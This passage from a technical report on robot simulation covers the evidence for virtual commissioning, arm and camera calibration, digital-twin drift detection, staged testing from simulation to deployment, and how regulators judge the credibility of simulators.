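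Savings from virtual commissioning are hard to measure because a company commissions each cell only once. *Nutzen der virtuellen Inbetriebnahme* (2006) adds that commissioning is too unpredictable to measure the time saved in an ordinary project. The paper therefore describes an experiment in which two groups of programmers wrote control software for the same plant, but only one group used virtual commissioning. Using the same plant keeps differences in plant difficulty from affecting the comparison, though with small groups the result still depends on who is in them.

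The best available figures come from an earlier small-scale experiment by members of Schamp's group. Testing the control program on a 3D model first cut the time needed to commission the real equipment by 73 percent and improved the program's quality by 31 percent, measured by the requirements it met before real commissioning began.

The 73 percent saving covers time on the real equipment but excludes the work of building and testing the model. If commissioning a cell normally takes 100 hours, it would now take 27. If the model takes another 60 hours to build and test, the total is 87, a saving of 13 percent. The company may still gain a great deal, because it can do those 60 hours before the machines arrive. *RobotGraffiti* (2024), which presents an augmented-reality tool for modelling robot cells, notes that the high initial cost of a model leads companies to keep using it during operation.

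Vendors report savings of a similar size with less to support them:

- Siemens' *Simulation shortens real commissioning time up to 70%* gives its figure as a maximum, which reveals nothing about a typical project.
- A customer quoted by Siemens reduced a plant's downtime from nine weeks to three. The customer credits both virtual commissioning and work on the cycle time, so the contribution of each is unknown.
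- Unity's *How SpiraTec is redefining manufacturing with open commissioning and collaborative innovation* claims a 30 percent reduction for a warehouse simulated with 12 virtual controllers.
- Scuzzarello told Exame that PepsiCo raised output by 20 percent and found up to 90 percent of potential problems before any physical work.

The PepsiCo percentage needs particular caution. Calculating it requires the total number of problems, including those that nobody has found yet.

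### Why a correct program misses on the floor

A robot's repeatability is how closely it returns to the same place when it repeats a movement. Its absolute accuracy is how close it gets to a place given as coordinates. An arm that always stops 5 millimetres to the left of its target, give or take a tenth of a millimetre, has excellent repeatability and poor accuracy.

Poor accuracy does little harm when an operator programs the arm by hand. The operator moves the gripper to the container and stores the joint angles, and the arm only has to return to them. A program written in a simulated cell instead specifies coordinates. The software converts these into joint angles using a model of the arm, and every difference between that model and the real arm becomes a position error. If one joint near the base is off by 0.01 degrees, the tool at the end of a 2-metre reach is off by

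2,000 mm × 0.01 × π/180 ≈ 0.35 mm

and a six-joint arm has six such errors.

Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, measured the total error on a KUKA KR30, an industrial arm with a reach of about 2 metres. The manufacturer gives its repeatability as 0.06 millimetres. When the researchers fitted only the position of the base and the dimensions of the tool, the model's predictions were off by 7.6 millimetres on average, more than a hundred times the repeatability figure.

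### Calibrating the arm

Tobuschat and colleagues moved the arm to thousands of random positions and measured the tool with a laser tracker, an instrument that follows a reflector and records its location. They then searched for the model parameters θ that minimize

Σ ‖p_predicted(q, T; θ) − p_measured‖²

where q is the set of commanded joint angles, T is the room temperature and p is the tool's position. (The researchers also added a small penalty to keep the gear corrections stable.) They divided the 4,571 usable measurements into five consecutive periods, fitted the model to four and tested it on the fifth.

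| What the model corrects | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Base position and tool dimensions only | 7.6 mm | not given |
| Geometry of the whole arm | 0.102 mm | 0.384 mm |
| Also bending under weight | 0.070 mm | 0.198 mm |
| Also expansion with temperature | 0.059 mm | 0.189 mm |
| Also errors in the gears | 0.027 mm | 0.097 mm |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the geometry. The remaining steps matter for machining but hardly for placing food containers.

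The results hold for a warm robot that approaches every position from the same direction, within a space of 1.2 by 0.7 by 0.9 metres. The model doesn't include play in the gears, which shifts the tool when the arm arrives from the other side. The fit also gave two of the arm's links physically impossible negative masses, because the researchers assumed that each link's weight acts at its midpoint and let the fit compensate. Such a model predicts positions very well, but its masses are unsuitable for calculating the force of a collision.

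*A novel step-by-step procedure for the kinematic calibration of robots* (2025) describes a calibration with cheaper equipment, a single draw-wire encoder, which measures distance by the length of wire pulled from a drum. To test the result, the researchers recorded 209 points on a flat granite plate. The points lay up to 0.32 millimetres from the best-fitting plane before calibration and less than 0.05 millimetres from it afterwards. This test reveals only some errors, since an arm that made every movement 1 percent too long would still trace a flat plane. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their method with a laser tracker.

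### Calibrating the tool, camera and workpiece

An accurate arm still misses if the model has the wrong gripper position. Suppose the fingertip is 1 millimetre to one side of where the model puts it. Turning the wrist by half a turn moves the error to the other side, so two picks at the same coordinates land 2 millimetres apart. To correct this, an operator touches one fixed pin with the fingertip from several directions. For each touch i,

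Rᵢp + tᵢ = c

where Rᵢ and tᵢ are the orientation and position of the wrist, p is the unknown offset of the fingertip and c is the unknown location of the pin. Software finds the p and c that fit all the touches best. If the result puts the fingertip within 0.1 millimetres, the same two picks land at most 0.2 millimetres apart.

A camera needs a similar calculation. The arm holds a printed target and shows it to a fixed camera from many positions, which gives

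AᵢX = YBᵢ

Aᵢ is the pose of the gripper relative to the robot's base, and Bᵢ is the pose of the target relative to the camera. The unknowns are X, the pose of the target relative to the gripper, and Y, the pose of the camera relative to the base. AᵢX and YBᵢ both give the pose of the target relative to the base, so they should agree.

Calibration results depend on where the measurements are taken. *Optimal Uncertainty-Aware Calibration for the AX=YB Problem* (2026) reports tests on a large ABB arm, with a laser tracker in place of the camera. The researchers recorded 100 sets of data in each of two working areas, and the data from the larger area was more uncertain. It therefore makes sense to calibrate where the robot will work.

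Repeated calibrations can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Laser-Tracker-Assisted Camera-to-Robot Calibration for Mobile Robots* (2026) compares 120 calibrations in each of two scenes against a point located with a laser tracker. In one scene, all 120 were accurate to better than a centimetre, and the errors scattered around the true position. In the other, the results shared a systematic error. Averaging more calibrations would remove the scatter but not the systematic error, which engineers need an independent reference point to detect.

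The last step is to measure the workpiece's position. If a 60-centimetre crate sits 0.1 degrees askew, a program that is correct at one end is about a millimetre off at the other. Measuring both ends to within 0.1 millimetres reduces the error along the whole edge to at most 0.1 millimetres.

The least accurate of these calibrations largely determines how well the cell performs. With independent errors of 0.1 millimetres for the arm, 0.2 for the tool, 1 for the camera and 0.1 for the crate, the combined error is

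√(0.1² + 0.2² + 1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.03 mm

Reducing the arm's error to 0.03 millimetres would lower the total error by less than a hundredth of a millimetre, so the engineers should improve the camera calibration first. They can also correct the remaining error while the robot works. *RobotGraffiti* cites research that uses features in images of the real cell to adjust a program written offline.

### When a model becomes a digital twin

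Companies often call the model used in virtual commissioning a digital twin, even if it isn't linked to a physical cell. Schamp and colleagues call an unlinked copy a digital model, and a copy that automatically receives data from the cell but sends none back a digital shadow.

ISO 23247, the manufacturing framework mentioned earlier, also addresses how often to update a twin. AMT's *Manufacturing Digital Twins* (2021) reports that Jan de Nijs of Lockheed Martin, speaking at a conference that year, gave the definition of a digital twin as a "fit-for-purpose digital representation" of something observable in manufacturing, with a means of keeping the two matched "at an appropriate rate of synchronization". A draft of Part 5 (ISO, 2025) uses "digital twin prototype" for a set of design information that isn't linked to a physical element. By that definition, the packing cell's model is at most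 a prototype until the cell exists and sends it data.

How often a twin should be updated depends on its use, as Kibira and Shao explain. A twin that warns of an approaching collision needs new joint positions many times a second. For checking clearances around the crate, measuring the fixture after each maintenance visit may be enough. A twin can therefore receive joint angles continuously and still model the crate inaccurately because nobody has measured it since a forklift hit the frame.

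### Drift

A robot arm expands as it warms, which moves the tool even when the program hasn't changed. Tobuschat and colleagues fitted expansion rates of 0.013 to 0.032 millimetres per metre for each degree. At a rate of 0.02, an arm with a 2-metre reach grows by about 0.2 millimetres when it warms by 5 degrees. The researchers saw drift even after a warm-up of about five hours. In a roughly 14-hour overnight test, the measured positions moved slowly with the room's temperature. After the researchers subtracted this drift, the arm returned, on average, to within 0.006 millimetres of its mean position.

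Wear slowly increases the play in gears, while a fixture can shift suddenly when someone knocks it or replaces a bolt. Software updates can also make the twin inaccurate, because new firmware may round corners differently or limit acceleration more strictly. The twin then still predicts the old motion, even though no part of the cell has been moved.

Engineers can detect drift by repeatedly comparing the predicted position with a measured one. The measurement has to come from outside the arm, for example from a camera tracking a marker on the gripper, because joint sensors can't detect a bent bracket or a fixture that has moved.

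Suppose the differences vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres, and the engineers want to detect a lasting shift of the same size. A single reading can't distinguish the two. A cumulative-sum test, a method from quality control, adds up small differences that persist:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − 0.05)

Here rₖ is the measured position minus the predicted one, in millimetres, and 0.05 is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from building up. The total never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes 0.5. In this invented example, the tool has shifted by about 0.1 millimetres:

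| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference (mm) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Total S (mm) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The ninth reading triggers the alarm, although no difference exceeds 0.21 millimetres. On average, a shift of 0.1 millimetres raises the total by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 per reading, so the alarm comes after about ten readings. An alarm triggered by any single difference above 0.3 millimetres would take about 44. A second total with the signs reversed detects shifts in the other direction.

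The test also gives false alarms. With both totals running and no shift, noise triggers one about every 470 readings, or every 20 minutes at one reading per packing cycle. Operators would soon ignore the alarms. Raising the threshold to 1 millimetre makes false alarms about 150 times rarer, roughly one every two days of continuous running. Detecting the shift then takes about 20 readings, or 50 seconds. These figures assume that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. Slow temperature changes break this assumption, so the model should correct for temperature first.

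### Has the twin gone out of date, or is the robot faulty?

An alarm means that the twin and the robot disagree, and either may need attention. If the software simply recalibrates the twin after every alarm, it can hide a developing fault. For example, if a worn gearbox moves the tool another 0.1 millimetres out of position each week, weekly recalibration keeps the difference between the twin and the robot near zero until the gearbox fails.

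Engineers can avoid this by keeping two models. One is updated to match the robot's current state and is used for planning. The other stays as it was when the robot passed its acceptance tests, and the difference between the two shows how far the robot has changed. Engineers also need to set limits on the fitted values, so that a joint is inspected if its correction keeps growing.

The pattern of the errors helps identify the cause. A shift at the crate but nowhere else suggests the crate's fixture has moved. If the direction of the shift turns with the wrist, the tool is probably bent. An error that depends on the direction of approach suggests play in the gears. Kibira and Shao list other signs of a robot's condition, including its repeatability, vibration, temperature and energy use, which can be seen in the current at the joints.

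Repeatability is especially useful to measure because recalibration can't restore it. If the tool always stops 0.5 millimetres to the left, the software can aim 0.5 millimetres to the right. But if it stops anywhere within 0.5 millimetres of the target, no fixed correction will help, and someone has to repair the robot.

### Why an update can invalidate earlier tests

A simulated test result applies only to the versions of the program and model used in the test. According to ETMM's *How to save project costs and improve quality with digital twins*, the machine builder MAG's models should all match the delivered machine by the end of a project. This is good practice, but the final model may therefore differ from the one engineers used for the virtual tests.

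With a conventional program, engineers can use the margins from the original tests to decide which ones to repeat. If the arm's elbow cleared a fence post by 4 millimetres and recalibration moves no part of the arm's path by more than 0.3 millimetres, the elbow still clears the post by at least 3.7 millimetres and the test doesn't need repeating. But if the crate has moved by 6 millimetres and the program moves the arm with it, the elbow could hit the post, so engineers need to repeat the test. They also need to check timing separately. A firmware update that slows the arm by 5 percent lengthens the 2.4-second packing cycle to 2.52 seconds, which is just too slow for the conveyor.

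A learned policy has no such margins. Moving the simulated camera by 2 millimetres slightly changes every image, which may make the policy choose a different grasp when it is near the limit of what it can handle. Engineers therefore have to rerun all the simulated tests.

Earlier comparisons between the simulator and the robot also go out of date, because the paired trials used to correct a failure rate measure the error of one version of the simulator. If only the model has changed, for instance because someone corrected the weight of a container, engineers can keep the real results and rerun the simulated half of each pair. If the robot has changed, they also need new real trials.

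They also shouldn't use the same trials to adjust the twin and to show that it is accurate. The full model of the KUKA arm had an average error of 0.0245 millimetres on the measurements used to fit it and 0.0268 millimetres on measurements from other periods. The difference was small because the researchers had thousands of measurements. With only 20 real rollouts and a dozen adjustable parameters, a twin could match every rollout and still predict the next one badly.

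A company has to record the versions used in each test to know which results are still valid. ISO's 2025 draft describes a "digital thread" that links the twins made during design, production and testing, so that users can trace how they evolved. For the packing cell, the record would include the controller's program, the firmware, the calibration values and the version of any learned policy the arm runs. An engineer who finds that the crate moved in March could then identify every clearance test that used its old position.

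## Which tests should come between simulation and deployment?

Developers can replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones a few at a time, so that a new failure probably comes from whatever they have just added. For the handover robot, which carries parts to a worker at a bench, a sensible order would be:

| Stage | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|
| A second simulator | Behavior that relies on the first simulator's errors |
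| The final software with a simulated robot | Slow computation, wrong units, late messages |
| Real controllers and sensors with a simulated robot | Delays in the electronics, firmware limits, failed emergency stops |
| The real robot, suspended or behind a fence | Falls, vibration, overheating |
| Reduced speed with dummy objects | Drops, bad grasps, excessive force |
| Supervised operation with trained staff | Blocked paths, awkward timing, needless stops |
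| Limited release | Wear, workers' habits, situations nobody listed |

Testing in this order also catches many faults while they do little harm. A reversed sign in the software wastes a few minutes at the second stage but can drive the arm into its own base at the fourth.

### Apollo's second simulator

Apptronik used two simulators to teach its humanoid, Apollo, to walk. Morgenstein and colleagues first trained a policy in Isaac Lab on a simplified robot, with no joint friction, no delay and no limits on torque or joint speed. They simplified it because a heavy robot needs stiff joint control to hold itself up, and with stiff control the random movements of early training require more torque than the motors can produce. They estimate that a robot c times as large in every dimension needs c⁴ times the stiffness but has motors with only c³ times the torque.

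The simplified policy wasn't suitable for the real robot. During its training, another network learned to predict the robot's next posture. The team then trained a new policy in MuJoCo on a full model of Apollo, which they had checked against the hardware. They rewarded the new policy for matching the predicted postures, and it ran on the robot without further training.

The MuJoCo stage can expose a gait that depends on unlimited torque. But the final policy was also trained in MuJoCo, so a good score there is not an independent check. The evidence that the method works is also weak, because the developer's position paper does not report the number of physical trials or falls.

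After the second simulator, developers run the final software on the robot's own computer. A training simulator usually waits for the policy to finish computing, but a real arm keeps moving. If the handover robot's policy makes 20 decisions a second, it has 50 milliseconds for each. A network that takes 30 milliseconds on a workstation but 70 on the robot will miss every deadline, even after passing all the earlier tests.

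### Inside a hardware-in-the-loop rig

In a hardware-in-the-loop rig for the handover robot, the real joint controllers send their usual motor commands. An interface reads them, and the simulator calculates how the arm would move. The interface then returns joint angles and motor currents in the format the real sensors use. Engineers can unplug a sensor or delay a message to test whether the emergency stop works, without risking injury from a moving arm.

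The simulation has to run in real time because the controllers do. *A Flexible MATLAB/Simulink Simulator for Robotic Floating-base Systems* (2022) reports that 45 seconds of a humanoid balancing on one foot took 46.5 seconds to compute. That is fast enough for a desktop study, but on a rig the simulated robot would end up 1.5 seconds behind the controllers. A slow simulation can also hide instability. If the simulated arm moves at half speed, a 20-millisecond controller delay lasts only 10 milliseconds in simulated time, so a controller that looks stable in the test may shake the real arm.

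Some rigs pass forces as well as signals between the hardware and the simulation. The German Aerospace Center's docking simulator, EPOS, uses industrial robots to reproduce the contact between two satellites. *Analytical and experimental stability investigation of a hardware-in-the-loop satellite docking simulator* (Zebenay, Boge and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which one robot pushes a probe against a metal sheet. A sensor measures the force 1,000 times a second, and software calculates how two free-floating satellites would respond to it. The software then sends the robot a new position, which the robot reaches 16 milliseconds later.

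This delay adds energy. As the probe moves in, the measured force belongs to an earlier, shallower position, so it is too small. On the way out it is too large, and the simulated satellites can separate faster than they met. For motion along one line,

m ẍ(t) = −k x(t − h) − b ẋ(t − h)

Here x is the commanded compression of the contact, m is the combined effective mass of the satellites, k and b are the contact's stiffness and damping, and h is the delay. For a short delay, x(t − h) is about x − hẋ, so the spring force is about −kx + khẋ. The khẋ term pushes in the direction of motion, which reduces the damping to about b − kh. The rig is therefore stable only if h is less than about b/k.

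With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a delay of 16 milliseconds cancels 16 newton-seconds per metre of damping. Zebenay and colleagues varied the damping from 0 to 100 by adding a calculated force to the measured one. The rig became stable at close to the damping their theory predicted, although they tested only one direction of motion.

Stiffer contacts tolerate much less delay. In *Active Compliance Control of a Position-Controlled Industrial Robot for Simulating Space Operations* (2022), He, Shen and colleagues calculated that with an undamped contact 176 times as stiff and a delay of 6 milliseconds, the contact speed would grow almost 15-fold in four cycles. *Modeling, Stability Analysis, and Testing of a Hybrid Docking Simulator* (2014) warns that this kind of instability can damage the rig.

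Adding too much damping can make a test misleading in the other direction. Suppose the real contact has a damping of 5 and engineers add 30 to be safe. The delay on the EPOS rig removes about 16, so the net damping would be about 5 + 30 − 16 = 19, nearly four times the real value. A probe that would bounce repeatedly in reality might settle at once on the rig. Adding 16 would cancel the delay's effect and leave the right value, so engineers need to measure the delay before they trust the result.

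### The first physical tests

Hardware tests can start with a single joint. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) proposes measuring each joint's torque, speed of response and heating on a test bench before whole-robot tasks such as walking and lifting. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) describes tests that progressed from one joint to a seven-joint arm, then to a wheeled-legged robot and a humanoid. A joint bench test could have shown Saturn Lite's high static friction before the robot fell.

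Low speed and dummy objects make early trials safer but hide some faults. Motors have more torque available at low speed, and a foam part is lighter than a steel one. Engineers therefore need to test the robot at full speed and with realistic weights behind a safety fence before anyone works beside it.

### Repeatable and cheaper physical trials

In a fair comparison of two policies, testers use the same object positions for both, alternate between the policies so that wear and heat affect both, and keep the scorer from knowing which one is running. Resetting the scene by hand takes most of the effort.

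*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automated this work. One network classifies each trial as a success or failure from the final camera image, and a separate policy puts the objects back. The team tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 rollouts for each combination. The success rates had an average correlation of 0.942 with those from trials run by people. In 24 hours, one cell completed about 850 rollouts and needed human help three times.

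SIMPLER, the simulated test suite, was much less reliable in the same study. One policy, Open π0, put an eggplant in a sink in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones. When it had to put the eggplant in a basket instead, it succeeded in 45 simulated trials and 7 real ones.

AutoEval introduced faults of its own. After about eight hours the motors overheated and scores drifted, so the cells now pause for 20 minutes every six hours. In a check of 50 rollouts, the system wrongly recorded three successes after failing to reset the scene. On a cloth-folding task it recorded 12 successes in 50 trials for Open π0, while people counted 3 in a separate 50. It also repeats any trial in which a hard collision makes a motor fail, and leaves the failed attempt out of the results. That may be reasonable for comparing skill, but those collisions are the most important ones to count in a safety test.

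*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks. A server assigned each evaluator two unnamed policies to run one after the other from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluators made 612 such comparisons among seven policies and then ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 rollouts in total. The paired comparisons produced a ranking closer to the one from all the rollouts than a fixed test with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy did. This result favors RoboArena somewhat, because the full ranking came from the same tasks and evaluators. Letting evaluators choose scenes also changes several conditions at once, which makes it hard to identify what caused a failure.

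Arm farms reduce the cost by running cheap robots in parallel. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) used three cells, with parts costing about $360 for one arm or $480 for two. It compared seven policies on 12 tasks, aiming for 30 rollouts of each combination, and kept 2,518 rollouts after removing two with incorrect resets. One operator watched all three cells and spent an estimated ten seconds per rollout resetting the scene and scoring the result.

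The operators placed objects at random without recording or matching the positions, and set no fixed time limits. A carton and some velcro wore out during the tests. One camera was misaligned and another slightly blurred for every policy except MolmoAct2, which gave MolmoAct2 an advantage. MolmoAct2 still finished sixth of seven, so the camera faults don't explain its low rank. They may have lowered the other policies' scores, though. Alternating between policies during testing would have spread such faults more evenly.

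### Setting a gate

A gate is a rule, written before testing starts, that decides whether the robot moves to the next stage. For the handover robot's trials with dummy parts, it might consist of:

- a requirement that the robot drop fewer than one part in 100 and never reach into a marked zone around the worker's place
- a trial count of 473 deliveries, with parts and positions drawn at random, of which at most one may end in a drop
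- a stopping rule that ends the test at the second drop or the first entry into the zone
- a return rule that sends any changed policy back to the second simulator

Allowing at most one drop in 473 deliveries gives 95 percent confidence that the drop rate is below one in 100. Allowing no drops in 300 deliveries gives the same confidence, but the team has to choose one plan in advance. If the team instead planned to start with 300 deliveries and extend the test to 473 whenever it saw one drop, a robot that drops exactly one part in 100 would pass 7.5 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent under either fixed plan.

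The return rule also has to cover failures that the simulator can't reproduce, such as the humanoid Digit's backward fall. If the robot reaches into the marked zone on the real floor but never in simulation, a simulated pass can't show whether the repair worked. The team has to correct the simulator first or test the repair physically.

Test equipment also needs to pass a check before it is used. Zhou and colleagues use a success detector or reset policy only if it works correctly more than 95 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to rank policies that often fail, but not to measure a failure rate of 1 percent. The automatic judges of generated videos have the same limitation.

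RoboArena tests new policies in stages. Software first checks that a policy accepts and returns data in the right format. A trained evaluator then runs it on a few scenes and tasks, ready to intervene, before other evaluators receive it. Atreya and colleagues compare this evaluator to the test driver of a self-driving car. A few supervised runs can catch a policy that thrashes about, but they are unlikely to catch one that is dangerous once in 1,000 runs.

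### What to repeat after a policy update

Suppose the handover robot drops slippery parts, so its developers retrain the policy with new demonstrations and change nothing else.

| Test | What to repeat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Both simulators | Everything | Retraining can change any behavior |
| Final software | Everything | The new network may compute more slowly |
| Controllers and sensors | Timing only | The wiring, firmware and emergency stop are the same |
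| Fenced robot and dummy parts | Everything, with the full trial count | The old trials measured the old policy |
| Stopping distance and contact force | New postures, heavier loads and higher speeds | The brakes and padding are the same |
| Supervised operation | Everything | Staff expect the old timing |
| Limited release | Start again with a few robots | The new policy has no record in use |

A firmware update would reverse some of these answers. The emergency stop and stopping distance would need full tests even though the policy had not changed.

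Running the old and new policies alternately on the same layouts helps show whether the update made anything worse. Small differences mean little, however. When Zhou and colleagues repeated tests of two unchanged policies two months apart, with 50 rollouts each time, success rates differed by 2 to 6 percentage points. Developers should also compare each task separately, because the new policy could have a better average and still be much worse at one task. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, π0.5 had the best overall success rate, 47.6 percent, but removed a tool from a toolbox in only 13 percent of attempts, while a much smaller specialist policy succeeded in 63 percent.

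Developers should keep the old policy available. If the new one fails in use, they can switch back without repeating the whole sequence of tests, provided the robot and its surroundings haven't changed.

### Are controlled tests too unlike the workplace?

A robot can pass all of these tests because the people running them keep the floor clear and know where to stand. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) argues that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot handles the rare, messy situations that determine whether it is safe. He cites Erikk Cass of the company iMerit, who contrasts a controlled factory with a home full of children, pets and clutter. Koetsier's argument is opinion rather than measurement, but RoboArena's results also suggest that performance in a narrow set of standard scenes is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

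The usual answer is to release the robot gradually, starting with a few machines at one site and expanding only while the results stay good. This exposes the robot to real clutter and people's habits while limiting the number of people at risk. While people are supervising the robot, developers should count every intervention as a failure, since nobody knows what the robot would have done without it.

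Gradual release works well for frequent, minor failures but poorly for rare injuries. After n deliveries without an injury, the 3/n bound still allows an average of 3g injuries in a next stage with g times as many deliveries. After 20,000 clean deliveries, a stage of 200,000 could bring an average of 30 injuries, and a stage of 40,000 could bring six. The true rate may be far lower, but 20,000 clean deliveries aren't enough to show that.

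Protection against injuries, such as a speed cap that the policy can't override, therefore has to work before the first worker approaches the robot. A limited release can then show how often the robot needs that protection. If the cap slows the robot twice a month at the first site and 40 times a month at the second, the developers have a reason to stop expanding before anyone is hurt.

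## When do standards bodies and regulators accept simulation as evidence?

Regulators accept simulated results when a developer can show that the simulator is accurate enough for the decision it supports. They ask for more proof when the decision depends heavily on the simulation and when a mistake could injure someone. There are written procedures for judging simulators used to evaluate medical devices and self-driving cars. Robot standards have no comparable procedure, though robot makers can include simulated results in their safety documents.

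These procedures assess a simulator's credibility. *Credibility is Everything*, a guide from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, defines credibility as trust in a model's predictions for a particular use, based on evidence from checking the model. A simulator can therefore be credible for one use and not for another.

### The V&V 40 method

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the V&V 40 standard for medical devices, though its steps would work for any simulation. Training slides from IMAG, a US interagency group on modelling, give the example of a company that simulates flow through a blood pump to predict whether the pump will damage blood.

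The company first states its question without mentioning the model, for example whether the pump damages enough blood to endanger a patient. It then defines the context of use, which is the simulation's exact role alongside other evidence. The simulation might help engineers choose between five designs before laboratory tests with real blood, or it might replace those tests.

The next step is to assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. *Context of Use Table*, a one-page template, suggests judging influence by asking how the decision might change without the model. An error in the flow simulation probably wastes a prototype if laboratory tests follow, but it could reach a patient if the simulation replaces those tests.

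The model risk determines how much evidence the company needs. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018) calls for more credibility the more heavily a decision relies on the model and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The company sets a goal for each kind of evidence before it runs the simulations:

- Code: the software gives the right answer to problems with known solutions.
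- Numerical error: the result hardly changes with shorter time steps or a finer grid.
- Inputs: the company has measured the important values and knows how uncertain they are.
- Comparison with experiment: the simulation matches physical tests run under the same conditions.
- Relevance: those tests measured the right quantity, under conditions close enough to the intended use.

Relevance is easy to neglect. A simulator might match 100 slow impacts on a force gauge almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence that it can predict a fast impact on a moving person.

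Under V&V 40, the company chooses its own goals and has to justify them, as the standard doesn't set a pass mark. If the company can't collect the evidence it planned, the IMAG slides suggest redefining the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the goals.

NASA-STD-7009, the US space agency's standard for models and simulations, also considers influence and consequence. It grew out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Unlike V&V 40, it includes a common scoring scale, from 0 to 4, for factors such as verification, validation, input data and uncertainty. The scores make weak points easy to spot, but they don't measure the error in a prediction, such as how many newtons a predicted force might be off by.

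### Two claims from one simulator

Suppose a company uses the same simulator for the packing arm, which follows a fixed program behind a fence, and for the handover robot, which runs a learned policy beside a worker. (The figures are illustrations.)

The first claim is that the arm does not hit the fence. In simulation, the arm clears the fence by 40 millimetres. The engineers allow 1 millimetre for error in the arm's calibration, 5 for error in the fence's position and 10 for the real arm rounding off corners in its path. The simulator checks distances every 10 milliseconds, so at 1 metre a second the tool is never more than 5 millimetres from a checked position. Even if all these errors narrow the gap at once, 19 millimetres remain. The consequence of a mistake is a bent gripper, and the simulation has little influence because the engineers will run the program on the real arm with nobody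 inside the fence.

The second claim is "this learned policy does not strike a worker's head above the limit". The first step is difficult because ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow impacts to the head, so the developer has to justify a limit before testing against it. A wrong answer could lead to a serious injury. The simulation also strongly influences the decision, since nobody can repeat the test on a person.

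| Evidence | Arm and fence | Policy and head |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Correct distances between shapes | Also correct contact forces, motor control and camera images |
| Numerical error | Frequent enough distance checks | Also time steps short enough for a hard, brief impact |
| Inputs | Positions of the arm and fence | Also masses, delays, lighting, the stiffness of a head and how people move |
| Comparison with experiment | A few measured positions and one run at full speed | Thousands of trials with a dummy, plus force measurements |
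| Relevance | Same arm and same path | The path varies, and a dummy doesn't lean in to look at a jammed part |

Errors in the second claim also multiply. Suppose the developer estimates that a worker's head comes within reach in one delivery out of 1,000, that the policy then hits it one time in 1,000, and that one hit in ten exceeds the limit. Together these give one excessive impact in 10 million deliveries. If each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the true rate is 27 times higher, or about one in 370,000. Checking the hit rate alone would take about 3,000 dummy trials without a hit and would leave the other two estimates untested.

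The developer could instead use the simulation only to choose which contacts to measure on the physical robot, and rely on a separate speed limiter to protect the worker. The simulation then has less influence on the decision, so the developer needs less evidence to justify using it.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognizes V&V 40 and published its own guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, in November 2023. The guidance recommends a risk-based framework for companies that submit simulation results when they apply to sell a device. An earlier draft had nine steps and drew heavily on V&V 40, according to Mezher (2022, *Computational modeling and simulation*).

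The guidance applies to models based on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. It doesn't apply to standalone machine-learning models (MedTech Intelligence, *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*). If a robot regulator set the same limit, the framework would cover MuJoCo but not a world model that generates video, and the world model's developer would need another way to justify it. The limit is sensible for now, because several of the checks assume that an engineer can inspect the model's equations and measure its inputs.

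### Automated driving in the European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles and covers simulation in detail. A manufacturer that wants to use simulated tests must write a "simulation handbook" for the approval authority. The handbook covers much the same evidence as V&V 40, as well as the management of the simulator and the skills of the people who use it.

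Several of the requirements address problems that also affect robot simulators. The manufacturer must store every simulator version that produced certification data and be able to trace each result to its version. It must identify which parameters affect the results most and calibrate those with particular care. If a model includes randomness, it must be possible to repeat a run exactly. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where needed. For example, if track tests show that a real car stops up to 0.6 metres beyond where the simulated one does, a simulated stop 0.5 metres short of a pedestrian shouldn't count as a pass.

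The assessment defines the range of conditions in which the simulator can serve as a "virtual proving ground" to support an approval. The regulation gives no figure for how closely simulated and real results must agree, so the manufacturer proposes and justifies a tolerance.

Some of the wording is hard to apply. The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", but no set of comparisons can guarantee that, as the re-test of SIMPLER on new tasks illustrates. The authority also "may not substitute its judgment" of the team's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this requires the authority to judge for itself, but it may have been meant to stop the authority from overruling the manufacturer.

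The regulation also lists separate driving tests, such as a pedestrian target crossing at 5 kilometres an hour and a cyclist at 15. In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added new test scenarios for these cars, including one with a small object just behind a curve on a ramp. It did not change the rules on simulator credibility.

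### The new UN rules

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where countries agree on vehicle rules. In 2024 the forum's guidelines on testing automated driving had a part on virtual testing. *ADS* (2024), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, records a proposal from July that year to turn that part into binding provisions. A United Nations regulation on driver assistance, where a human remains responsible for the car, already has an annex on virtual testing.

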